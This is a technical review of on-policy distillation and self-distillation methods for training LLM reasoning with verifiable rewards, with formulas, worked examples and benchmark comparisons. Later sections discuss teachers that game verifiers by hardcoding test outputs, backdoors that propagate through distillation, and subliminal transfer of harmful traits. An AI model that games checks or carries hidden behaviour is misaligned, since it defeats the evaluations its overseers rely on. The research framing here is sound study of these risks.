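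$$w_t = \exp\big(\text{sign}(\hat A)\,R_t\big), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big]$$

In a correct rollout, $w_t$ is the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so tokens that fit the reference answer get more credit. In a wrong rollout, the ratio is inverted, so tokens that don't fit it get a larger penalty. Since $w_t$ is always positive, the teacher can't change the sign of a token's advantage.

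In the earlier group, the correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones have −0.58. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with student probability 0.5 and teacher probability 0.25 gets an advantage of 1.56 in the correct rollout and −0.64 in a wrong one. A token with student probability 0.3 and teacher probability 0.6 gets 1.90 and −0.52. This second token's advantage is still negative in a wrong rollout, whereas the weighted sum with equal weights raised its probability there.

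The experiments used difficult problems with images and five test sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5 |
| OPSD | 52.5 |
| SDPO | 52.7 |
| GRPO plus OPSD, weighted sum | 52.9 |
| GRPO | 53.9 |
| RLSD | 56.2 |

RLSD scored 2.3 points above GRPO, and Yang and colleagues report that it also beat GRPO trained for twice as many steps. Simply adding the privileged teacher's loss to GRPO's did worse than GRPO alone.

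The teacher seems unlikely to explain RLSD's gain, though. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 50 steps, so the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10% at the start, and the last 150 of the 200 steps are plain GRPO. A small early difference could still improve the rest of training, but with one model and no repeated runs, the gain could well be due to chance. The methods also gave their teachers different information. RLSD's teacher received only the final answer, while OPSD's received full reasoning traces from a 235-billion-parameter model.

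RLSD limits leakage but does not rule it out, although Yang and colleagues also present a proof that it cannot leak. The teacher can't reverse any token's update, but it can change the direction of the whole update, which is a weighted sum over many tokens, by changing the weights. If the student happens to write "the reference solution" in a correct rollout, the teacher's high score increases the credit for those words. The tight limits on $w_t$ keep this effect small.

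RLSD also loses one of the main benefits of having a teacher, which is being able to learn from groups in which every rollout fails. It multiplies the GRPO advantage, which is zero for those groups.

### Losing the habit of doubt

A teacher that has the answer has no reason to write "wait" or to check a step, and a student can pick up this subtler habit too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model different amounts of help and counted its uses of ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". They used DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model and 100 problems that it solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time.

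| What the model saw | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Doubt words per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the shorter text, but doubt also becomes about a third as frequent within it.

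Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses. The set written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0, while the set written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2. The two sets also differ in length by a factor of six, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expressing doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models learned from 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. The models reasoned less well and corrected themselves less often, even though no reference solution was involved.

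The same damage appeared in on-policy training on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO with a teacher that saw full solutions lowered the AIME score by about 40% and the AMC 2023 score by about 15%. The scores fell less when the teacher saw solutions without their reasoning.

To test whether the missing doubt words were a cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO but forced the advantage of each of the ten words to −0.5 or lower, even in correct rollouts. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This supports their explanation, but the evidence would be stronger with a control that penalised ten equally common neutral words, since penalising frequent tokens in correct solutions could hurt accuracy for other reasons.

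In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, looking at checking steps as well as single words. The OPSD-trained model rarely went back to revise its reasoning, with a revision rate of 0.06 compared with 0.41 after GRPO. It also used less than a fifth as many doubt words relative to the length of its output. Its individual steps were about as accurate as those of the GRPO-trained model (59.1% and 58.4%).

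Some of that difference may come from GRPO making responses more hesitant rather than OPSD making them less so. Kim and colleagues found that, with Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode off, GRPO quickly made its responses longer and more hesitant, and accuracy rose. OPSD improved Zhang and colleagues' model only slightly, from 13.1 before training to 15.0 after.

### Why results differ between tasks

SDPO shortened responses and raised accuracy in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments. In Kim and colleagues' experiments it also shortened responses, but accuracy fell. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the training and test problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, split at random between training and testing. On LiveCodeBench, the same 131 problems are used for both training and testing, with half of the test cases held back. In the mathematics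 runs, the student trained on thousands of different problems and was tested on competitions it had not seen.

One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. SDPO never improved the student's scores on AIME 2024 or MATH500. Those scores fell most with the smallest training sets and stayed below their starting level even with the full dataset. Narrow training data therefore makes self-distillation look good when the test problems resemble the training problems, but it doesn't prevent the harm to performance on other problems.

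*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on code, science, tool use and mathematics, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The gains from SDPO and OPSD did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. The paper attributes these gains largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had. The self-distillation gradient also aligned only weakly with the gradient that would raise expected reward, much as Armandpour and colleagues found for other teachers.

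A student can improve by picking up behaviour the teacher already had, which is easy to mistake for learning from the answer. For example, a teacher running in long reasoning mode can improve a student that responds directly, even without a reference solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* cites a study in which such reference-free teaching accounted for much of the gain.

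However, Hübotter and colleagues' student lost little on other tasks after training on LiveCodeBench. Its score rose from 62.5 to 62.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fell from 83.9 to 83.2 on a test of following instructions. On average across all the held-out tests, it lost slightly less than the GRPO-trained student. But these tests probably depend less on long self-correction than AIME does.

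The results also depend on what the teacher sees. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. It ranks the information given to the teacher by how much that information presupposes the solution, and rates error messages as safer than a complete solution. Hübotter and colleagues' comparison on programming problems fits this ranking only partly. The student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the program's output, 42.6% when it saw only a successful rollout, and 48.3% when it saw both. Adding the student's own failed attempt to both lowered the score to 44.5% and made the student's output less varied. The successful rollouts were the student's own, so they contained no reasoning beyond its ability, which may explain why they did no obvious harm.

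The two groups also disagree on whether the teacher should change during training. A teacher whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's can improve as the student does. Hübotter and colleagues' student did about as well with such a teacher (49.3%) as with a frozen one (48.8%), but training diverged when the teacher copied the student at every step. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics runs, even a slowly updated teacher made results worse, because as the student grew more confident, so did the teacher. Kim and colleagues used an update rate five times as high (0.05 instead of 0.01), so the results don't necessarily conflict.

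### Pushing away from the teacher

If imitating the teacher removes doubt, pushing the student away from the teacher might add it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B by reversing the sign of the teacher log-ratio at every token. The student's responses kept getting longer and using more doubt words. Accuracy briefly rose above GRPO's, then collapsed because the individual steps became less accurate.

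They found that the two directions cause harm at different tokens. The *entropy* of the student's next-token probabilities is high where several continuations are plausible and low where the next token is nearly certain. In a test without training, they drew some tokens of a response from the teacher's distribution instead of the student's. Replacing low-entropy tokens improved step accuracy by 18.3%, while replacing high-entropy tokens cut the frequency of doubt words by 86.2%. The second result partly follows from the choice of tokens, since words like "wait" tend to appear where the student is uncertain.

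Their method, *direction-adaptive self-distillation* (DASD), follows the teacher where the student is certain and opposes it elsewhere. It adds a correction to the outcome advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A + \beta\,\omega_t\,\bar R_t, \qquad \omega_t = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tau - H_t}{s_H}\Big)\,\sigma\big(|\bar R_t| - 1\big)$$

Here $\bar R_t$ is the teacher log-ratio divided by the rollout's median absolute log-ratio, $H_t$ is the student's entropy, and $s_H$ is the typical spread of entropy in the rollout. The logistic function $\sigma$ weakens the correction where the two predictions barely differ. Suppose a token's entropy is two spreads above the threshold $\tau$ and $\bar R_t = 2$, which means the teacher favours the token. Then $\omega_t = -0.96 \times 0.73 = -0.70$ and the correction is $-1.4\beta$, so the teacher's preference for the token lowers the student's probability of producing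 it.

By default, $\tau$ is the 20th percentile of a rollout's entropies, so the method opposes the teacher at about 80% of tokens, although only weakly at those just above the threshold. These are the average scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| OPSD | 23.6 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| SDPO | 23.6 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
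| GRPO | 33.8 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| RLSD | 35.1 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| DASD | 37.7 | 49.5 | 52.5 |

Plain self-distillation gained essentially nothing at any size. RLSD beat GRPO by 1.3 points at one size, trailed it by 0.6 at another and beat it by 1.0 at the third. Its lead was smaller than in Yang and colleagues' own test, which strengthens the suspicion that RLSD's teacher contributes little. DASD beat GRPO by 3.7 to 6.0 points.

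RLSD and DASD treat uncertain tokens in opposite ways. In a correct rollout, RLSD gives extra credit to an uncertain token that the reference answer supports, while DASD reduces that token's credit. DASD also adds its correction instead of multiplying, so the teacher still affects groups in which every rollout fails, and it can reverse a token's update if $\beta$ is large enough.

DASD's advantage over GRPO seems to depend on both its smooth change of direction and the factor $\sigma(|\bar R_t|-1)$. On AIME 2024, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 35.0 with DASD and 32.5 with GRPO, which used no teacher. Replacing the smooth change with a hard threshold lowered DASD's score to 31.5, and removing the factor lowered it to 29.4, both below GRPO's score.

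## Teacher habits that an outcome check cannot see

A verifier gives every correct response the same reward, however the student got there, so the ideal student keeps a teacher's 9-to-1 preference between two correct solutions at any weight. For the same reason, the outcome reward doesn't stop the student from learning any teacher habit that leaves the final answer unchanged, or some habits that slightly reduce accuracy.

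The combined objective gives a rough idea of how much a habit can cost and still survive. Suppose the student controls only how often it uses the habit and otherwise writes as the teacher would. If the habit changes the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta$, maximising the outcome reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL gives

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_T}{1-h_T}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $h_T$ and $h$ are the shares of the teacher's and the student's responses that show the habit. Take a teacher that shows it 90% of the time, and $\beta = 0.02$. A habit that costs nothing stays at 90%, and one that lowers accuracy by 2 points falls only to 77%. One that lowers accuracy by 20 points practically disappears.

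Researchers have mostly studied these habits in students that learned from a teacher alone. When an experiment did not include an outcome reward, we infer from this formula that the habit would persist if one were added.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A student can take an invalid step and still reach the right answer, for example because two errors cancel or it guesses correctly. GRPO then reinforces the invalid step along with everything else in the rollout.

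A teacher that assigns a faulty step low probability penalizes it, but whether the penalty outweighs the outcome reward depends on the problem's difficulty. With equal weights on the two rewards, the only correct rollout in a group of four gets an outcome advantage of 1.73. The teacher's penalty outweighs this only if its probability for the token is below 18% of the student's. When three of the four rollouts are correct, the advantage falls to 0.58 and the threshold rises to 56%. When all four are correct, the advantage is zero and only the teacher's reward affects the update. So a good teacher will probably correct faulty steps mainly on problems the student finds easy. If the teacher tends to take the same shortcut as the student, both rewards reinforce it.

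To check which competition problems their trained students could solve, Cui and colleagues reviewed by hand the cases where a trained student had found the answer and the untrained one had not. They judged the trained student's derivation in nine of these cases and found three derivations invalid, although the final answers were right. These problems were at the edge of the students' ability, where lucky answers make up more of the successes, so the rate of invalid derivations among ordinary correct answers is probably far below one third. The students trained on the teacher's scores alone, and the review doesn't show whether the faulty steps came from the teacher. But a verifier that checks only the final answer would have given all three solutions full reward.

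### Style, length and confidence

Phrasing rarely affects whether an answer is correct, so an outcome check should do little to stop a student from picking up its teacher's style. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that style a student keeps by trying to identify the teacher from the student's writing. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on text from five much larger models. The tasks were summarisation, question answering and following instructions.

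A simple classifier using only the student's sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, identified the right teacher in roughly 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the dataset. The paper reports two slightly different sets of accuracies, both well above the 20% expected from guessing. Overall similarity between the student's and the teacher's text was almost useless for identifying the teacher, as was the probability that each teacher assigned to the student's text. One teacher, Gemma, even assigned a low probability to its own student's summaries. A student can therefore pick up a teacher's sentence patterns without writing text that the teacher scores highly.

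These students learned from text that the teacher wrote. OPD instead trains the student on the teacher's probability for every token, including tokens that only affect phrasing. Style should therefore transfer at least as easily under OPD, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Copying a teacher's confidence is more serious than copying its sentence patterns. Thinking Machines Lab notes, citing earlier work, that a student trained on teacher-written text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. An outcome reward would do little to correct this, because it gives confident and hesitant wrong answers the same reward of 0. The tone of wrong answers is therefore also left to the teacher. Tone can also affect accuracy, as when students express less doubt after training with teachers that see the answer, and in those cases the outcome reward can influence tone.

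In KDRL, which trains on both rewards, a larger teacher weight made responses longer, as mentioned earlier. This is consistent with the student copying a wordier teacher, but the extra length could also come from the incentives to pad that OPD creates by itself.

### Fewer ways to reach a solution

If a teacher strongly favours one method, its student may stop using the others. An outcome reward alone doesn't preserve variety either, so a teacher that uses many methods could help. The choice of training problems also affects variety. In Li and colleagues' runs, training on the teacher's own problems made the student's output less varied.

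The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model has written $n$ responses to a problem and $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 8 of 256 responses are correct, pass@1 is 3%, pass@32 is 66% and pass@256 is 100%. A high pass@1 means the model usually succeeds, while pass@k at large $k$ measures *coverage*, the share of problems the model can solve at all.

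Cui and colleagues compared coverage before and after OPD on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The student was the one they had successfully trained with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher. In a separate run, its teacher was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, another copy of the same model that had undergone further reinforcement learning. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem. OPD clearly raised the success rate for single attempts, but this advantage over the original student shrank as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. The student became more reliable on 90.6% of the problems it could already solve when JustRL was the teacher, and on 84.4% when DeepScaleR was.

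They then looked for problems that only a trained student could solve. For each candidate, they drew 768 more responses from the initial student and reviewed the solutions by hand, and none of the candidates qualified. In the audited results, the initial student could solve 73 problems, the JustRL student 65 and the DeepScaleR student 63.

Most of the eight-to-ten-problem gap in these numbers comes from the audit. Only the initial student got extra attempts, and the manual review could only raise its total or lower the trained students' totals. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the gap. Undoing the changes they list gives about 67 problems for the initial student and 66 and 65 for the trained ones, all with 256 attempts. OPD may therefore have reduced the student's total by one or two problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

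Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a weaker student and larger teachers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and, separately, with OPD from several Qwen3 teachers of up to 32 billion parameters. The OPD students led clearly up to about 64 attempts per problem, but the base model caught up with both the OPD and GRPO students as attempts rose toward 1,024.

In both experiments, training seems to have made rare successes common. This can be a large practical gain, since few users will sample a thousand answers and check them all. But neither experiment shows new capability, which would require the trained student to solve a problem that the initial student cannot solve in any number of attempts. The gain at 64 attempts in Alibaba's Qwen3 report is also consistent with rare successes becoming common, because Wang and colleagues' students were also still ahead at 64 attempts.

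The conclusion that OPD adds no capability is weaker than it looks, for a few reasons:

- High $k$ rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Real guesses are less evenly spread, but some of a base model's late catch-up on such problems could be luck. Cui and colleagues guarded against this by checking the initial student's extra solutions by hand.
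- Their two teachers came from the student itself by reinforcement learning, so they may have had little new ability to pass on. Wang and colleagues' larger teachers are a better test in this respect.
- Both experiments used small students and mathematics problems.

They are also a weak measure of variety within a problem, because a student that has dropped four of its five methods for a problem still counts as solving it. The earlier finding that responses to a given problem became more alike during OPD is more direct evidence, but it relies on a count of edited characters, which can't distinguish a new method from a rewording. Neither group trained on both rewards together, so the effect of the combination on coverage is an inference.

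### Using several teachers

One remedy for narrowing is to train teachers with different strengths and distil all of them. Lu, Chen and Tang (2026), in *Beyond the Best Teacher*, trained four such teachers from the same starting model with GRPO. They trained the first on all the problems. After each round, they dropped every problem that at least one teacher already solved more than half the time, and trained the next teacher on the rest.

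The distillation uses the verifier to choose and weight the teachers for each problem. A teacher is included only if it solves the problem often enough, and its weight grows with its success rate. If two teachers qualify with success rates of 75% and 50%, their weights are 73% and 27%. This is on-policy distillation with outcome-based teacher selection rather than a sum of two rewards, because the verifier does not reward the student's own rollouts.

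Averaging can weaken the influence of a single teacher whose approach is unusual but better. The method therefore adds a small extra loss when one teacher is clearly the best on a problem. This loss raises the student's probability for tokens that the best teacher favours much more than the others do.

| Measure | Best single teacher | Student of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, 1.7B | 16.37 | 16.70 |
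| LiveCodeBench, average of 8 attempts, 1.7B | 19.23 | 20.83 |
| LiveCodeBench, at least one success in 8, 1.7B | 34.31 | 32.87 |
| Instruction following, 1.7B | 26.67 | 28.50 |
| Mathematics average, 4B | 20.55 | 21.97 |

The student beat the best teacher on every average, though the first gain is small enough to be noise. Without the extra loss, the smaller student averaged 15.99 in mathematics. With equal weights as well, it averaged 15.81, which is worse than the best teacher. The full method averaged 16.10 with two teachers instead of four.

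The third row is the most direct evidence about narrowing, and it shows the student doing slightly worse than one of its teachers. The student became more reliable in programming but did not solve a wider range of problems.

The teachers themselves did solve more problems as a group. In mathematics, at least one of the four found a solution within eight attempts on 59.3% of problems, compared with 52.7% for four teachers that each trained on a random quarter of the data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first teacher in the sequence trained on the whole dataset, but the four teachers together still seem to offer more than the student learned from them.

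Using several teachers should dilute a habit that only one of them has, but it protects less against a habit they all inherited from a common starting model. Lu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show what happened to reasoning errors or style habits.

### A teacher that has learned to game the verifier

An outcome check with only a few tests can pass a program that hardcodes the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. If a teacher learned this trick during its own reinforcement learning, it gives the trick a high probability, and the outcome check gives it a reward of 1.

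In this case, adding an outcome reward makes matters worse. The exploit raises the measured success rate, so $\Delta$ in the formula above is positive. Suppose the teacher uses the exploit in 5% of its responses and the exploit raises the pass rate by 10 points. With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds of using it grow by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, so the ideal student uses it 89% of the time, compared with 5% for a student that matched the teacher.

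The teacher may also help the student find the exploit. A student trained on outcomes alone gets no reward for an exploit it never tries. With OPD, the teacher can raise the probability of the tokens that lead to the exploit, until the student tries it and gets the outcome reward as well.

This argument comes from the formulas, and there is little direct evidence for it. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory post, reports a suggestive result. Seven attempts to make a 0.5-billion-parameter model exploit a flawed score in the word game Wordle through GRPO all failed, but distillation from a scripted teacher that exploited the score worked. The strongest resulting model solved more games than before (64.5%, up from 53.0%), but its score on a stricter measure that also counts speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A check of solved games alone would have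 shown only the improvement. However, the teacher was a script, not a language model, and the study used a single random seed.

Filtering out bad responses may not stop such transfer. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a hidden behaviour into a teacher and found that it still reached the student through OPD when they removed the student's harmful responses. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that matching a teacher can pass on behaviour that ordinary safety evaluations miss.

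Selecting teachers by their pass rates, as Lu and colleagues do, would not help against an exploit that the teacher and student share, because a teacher that games the verifier has a high pass rate and would get more weight. A second check with different flaws, such as tests that neither the teacher nor the student trained on, should help more, because a trick aimed at the first tests would no longer earn reward.

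### Traits carried by unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the set-up. The experimenter gives a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, through an instruction or fine-tuning. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and a student trained on these answers acquires the trait.

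Traits pass from teacher to student most consistently when both derive from the same model, although later work found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Removing suspicious content doesn't reliably prevent this. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), traits have transferred even when the training text was faithfully paraphrased or when its content contradicted them.

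Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more likely also makes a certain animal's name more likely. Another is that the effect comes from the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a *steering vector*, a fixed shift in its internal activations that imitates the teacher's bias. In that paper's experiments, subliminal learning occurred only under low-rank training, which updates a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

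In OPD, the teacher's probabilities can also carry the trait, even though the student never trains on text that the teacher wrote. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this with a preference for bears in Pythia-160M, a very small model, using top-k OPD. The preference passed to the student at every value of k shown, most strongly when k was between 5 and 30. With k at 10, removing the names of ten animals from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but left it above the baseline. Much of the signal was therefore in the probabilities of those names, and some of it was elsewhere.

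Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a more worrying trait on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a safe model on harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used the result as the teacher. The student started from the original safe model and trained on harmless prompts. They compared three ways of training it:

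- fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote
- matching the teacher's full next-token probabilities on that text
- sampled-token OPD

The student picked up the harmful behaviour in all three cases. OPD transferred about as much of it as matching the full probabilities did, and more than fine-tuning on the teacher's text. For a given teacher, the choice of prompts and responses affected how much of the behaviour the student inherited, but the teacher determined where it appeared. It appeared most on the kind of task the teacher had been fine-tuned on, such as giving advice, and carried over fairly easily to other subjects.

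None of these experiments included an outcome reward. An outcome reward for mathematics should do little to stop this kind of transfer. Bad medical advice or a love of bears doesn't change the answer to an equation, so $\Delta$ in the formula is zero.

It is less clear how far the results apply to large training runs. Teacher and student often share a starting model in those runs, since developers like to use specialised copies or earlier checkpoints of a student as its teachers. But Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training. If the steering-vector experiments are a good guide, the effect could be much weaker when a developer updates all the weights.

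The trait was also easy to reverse. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, an aligned teacher restored the student's safe behaviour, and so did training on safe responses from almost any single combination of subject and task. A short final stage of such training looks like an easy precaution against broadly harmful behaviour. It may not remove a trait that the safe responses never contradict, such as a preference for bears or for one style of proof.

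## Using the outcome check to decide when to trust the teacher

A weighted sum applies the teacher's score to every token, whether or not the rollout succeeded. Gating makes the use of that score depend on the verifier's result. RLSD also lets the outcome set the direction of each update, but it scales an outcome advantage, while most gates scale the teacher's score.

Suppose a student writes one correct and one wrong rollout for the same prompt, and both contain the same two tokens. The student gives the first token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so the teacher log-ratio is +0.69. For the second token, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.15, so the log-ratio is −0.29. Plain OPD uses these scores in both rollouts, so it discourages the second token in the correct rollout and encourages the first token in the wrong one. Gating methods differ in how they handle these two cases.

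### Gating whole rollouts

Akhondzadeh and colleagues call their method reward-gated OPD (RG-OPD). It compares the total log-probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a rollout, $L_T$ and $L_S$, and keeps the rollout only if

$$(A > 0 \text{ and } L_T > L_S) \quad\text{or}\quad (A \le 0 \text{ and } L_T < L_S)$$

where $A$ is the rollout's GRPO advantage. Kept rollouts get the ordinary reverse-KL loss, and the others contribute nothing.

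In the example, $L_T - L_S$ is 0.69 − 0.29 = +0.40 for both rollouts, so the gate keeps the correct one and drops the wrong one. But it keeps the whole correct rollout, so training still discourages the second token. If that token had scored −0.9, both totals would be negative. The gate would then drop the correct rollout and keep the wrong one, and training would encourage the wrong rollout's first token. In a long rollout, a few extreme tokens can determine the sign of the total. A mismatched end marker at −6.7, like the one described earlier, outweighs nine tokens at +0.69.

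Akhondzadeh and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one and tested it on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and instruction following. With test responses limited to 1,024 tokens, RG-OPD averaged 46.9 and reverse-KL distillation averaged 44.0. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.7 and 50.9. Both methods lowered the student's score on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, from 52.1 to 48.6 with RG-OPD and to 46.3 with reverse-KL distillation.

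The gate gave no consistent gain on tests that rank fixed answer options by probability. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the student's score fell from 89.5 to 79.0. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring doesn't suit models tuned to write free text, and the teacher scored below the untrained student there.

*Uni-OPD* (2026) compares the rollouts in a group with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. It averages the teacher log-ratio over each rollout and requires the lowest average among the correct rollouts to exceed the highest among the wrong ones by a margin $\delta$. If a group fails this test, *margin masking* discards it, while *margin shifting* keeps it and raises the correct averages or lowers the wrong ones until the margin is met.

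Both averages in the example are +0.20, so masking discards everything. With $\delta = 0.2$, shifting can add 0.1 to the correct average and subtract 0.1 from the wrong one. The wrong rollout's average is still positive, at +0.10, because the rule enforces the order of the rollouts and not their signs. The rule can therefore handle a teacher that scores nearly everything negative, but a single odd rollout can determine how the whole group is treated.

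### Gating single tokens

*SG-OPD* (2026) compares the sign of the teacher log-ratio with the sign of the rollout's GRPO advantage at every token. Where they agree, the method extrapolates past the teacher as ExOPD does, with $w = 1.8$. Where they conflict, it multiplies the log-ratio by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. (The paper's formula gives the teacher's advantage the opposite sign from its own illustration. Read literally, it would boost the conflicting tokens, so the illustration is presumably what the code does.)

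The paper describes the gate as muting conflicting tokens, but its best run used $\beta = 1$, which applies ordinary OPD to those tokens. Without the method's other component, $\beta = 1$ averaged 28.8 and $\beta = 0.7$ averaged 28.3. Replacing the teacher's score on conflicting tokens with the GRPO advantage gave 27.1, below plain OPD's 27.6. So the gain came from strengthening the teacher's signal where it matched the verifier. The paper lists no run that removes the conflicting tokens altogether.

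Lin and colleagues do remove them. Their method, on-policy distillation with verifiable reward (OPDVR), replaces the teacher log-ratio $R_t$ with

$$\tilde R_t = \begin{cases}\max(0, R_t) & \text{if the rollout is correct}\\ \min(0, R_t) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The verifier decides which direction is allowed, and the teacher decides how far to go. The rule adds no new setting to tune. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflicting token, and the gate sets both to zero:

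- A Type I token is in a correct rollout, and the student gives it more probability than the teacher does. OPD would lower it.
- A Type II token is in a wrong rollout, and the teacher gives it more probability than the student does. OPD would raise it.

Throughout training, these two groups made up 48% to 50% of all tokens with a 4-billion-parameter student and 40% to 44% with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. *SG-OPD* similarly found a conflict in 53% of the tokens where neither signal was near zero.

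The larger student's gain over plain OPD came mostly from competition problems, while its score on MATH500 fell from 85.5 to 84.7. Its responses also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 6,700 during training, so the gate does not remove the pressure toward longer responses.

### Adjusting the teacher's strength for each prompt

Shi and colleagues' method, verifiable on-policy distillation (VOPD), measures how well the teacher's ranking of a prompt's rollouts matches the verifier's. It then strengthens or weakens the teacher's influence for the whole prompt, rather than for individual rollouts or tokens.

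Let $V_i$ be the outcome of rollout $i$, and let $D_i$ be the implicit teacher reward added up over its tokens, with the student's starting checkpoint as the reference model. Shi and colleagues standardise both within the group and look for the multiple of the teacher's scores that comes closest to the GRPO advantages in squared error. The answer is the correlation between the two:

$$c = \frac{\tfrac1n\sum_i (V_i-\bar V)(D_i-\bar D)}{\sigma_V\,\sigma_D}$$

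For example, four rollouts might have outcomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and teacher scores −10, −14, −12, −20. The mean score is −14, so the scores deviate from it by +4, 0, +2 and −6, with a standard deviation of 3.74. The outcomes deviate from their mean by +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The products of the paired deviations average (2 + 0 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, and dividing by both standard deviations gives $c = 1/(0.5 \times 3.74) \approx 0.53$.

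VOPD then adds $\lambda c$ times the implicit teacher reward to the OPD objective. At each prefix, the student's target becomes

$$q(a\mid s) \propto p_T(a\mid s)\left(\frac{p_T(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\lambda c}$$

This is ExOPD's target with $w = 1 + \lambda c$, except that $w$ depends on the prompt. The target covers every token in the vocabulary, so the verifier's result also affects tokens that the student never wrote. In practice, Shi and colleagues compute the target over the student's 16 most probable tokens.

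In the earlier three-token example, the student starts with a probability of 0.3 for the token to which the teacher assigns 0.6. With the default $\lambda = 0.25$, the student's target is 0.67 when $c = 1$, 0.64 when $c = 0.53$, and 0.52 when $c = -1$. So even at $c = -1$, when the verifier contradicts the teacher as strongly as possible, the student still moves most of the way to the teacher. At this $\lambda$, a negative $c$ only makes the student stop a little short of the teacher's probability, although Shi and colleagues describe it as opposing the teacher's direction.

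The table below shows what each method does to the four tokens in the first example. The rows for SG-OPD and VOPD assume the student is still at its starting checkpoint, and the VOPD row takes $c = 0.53$ from the group of four. The shifting row assumes every token in a rollout shifts by the same amount.

| Method | Correct rollout, teacher favours | Correct rollout, teacher disfavours | Wrong rollout, teacher favours | Wrong rollout, teacher disfavours |
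|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | +0.69 | −0.29 | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| OPD plus GRPO, equal weights | +1.69 | +0.71 | −0.31 | −1.29 |
| RG-OPD | +0.69 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Uni-OPD, masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uni-OPD, shifting | +0.79 | −0.19 | +0.59 | −0.39 |
| SG-OPD, $\beta = 1$ | +1.25 | −0.29 | +0.69 | −0.52 |
| OPDVR | +0.69 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
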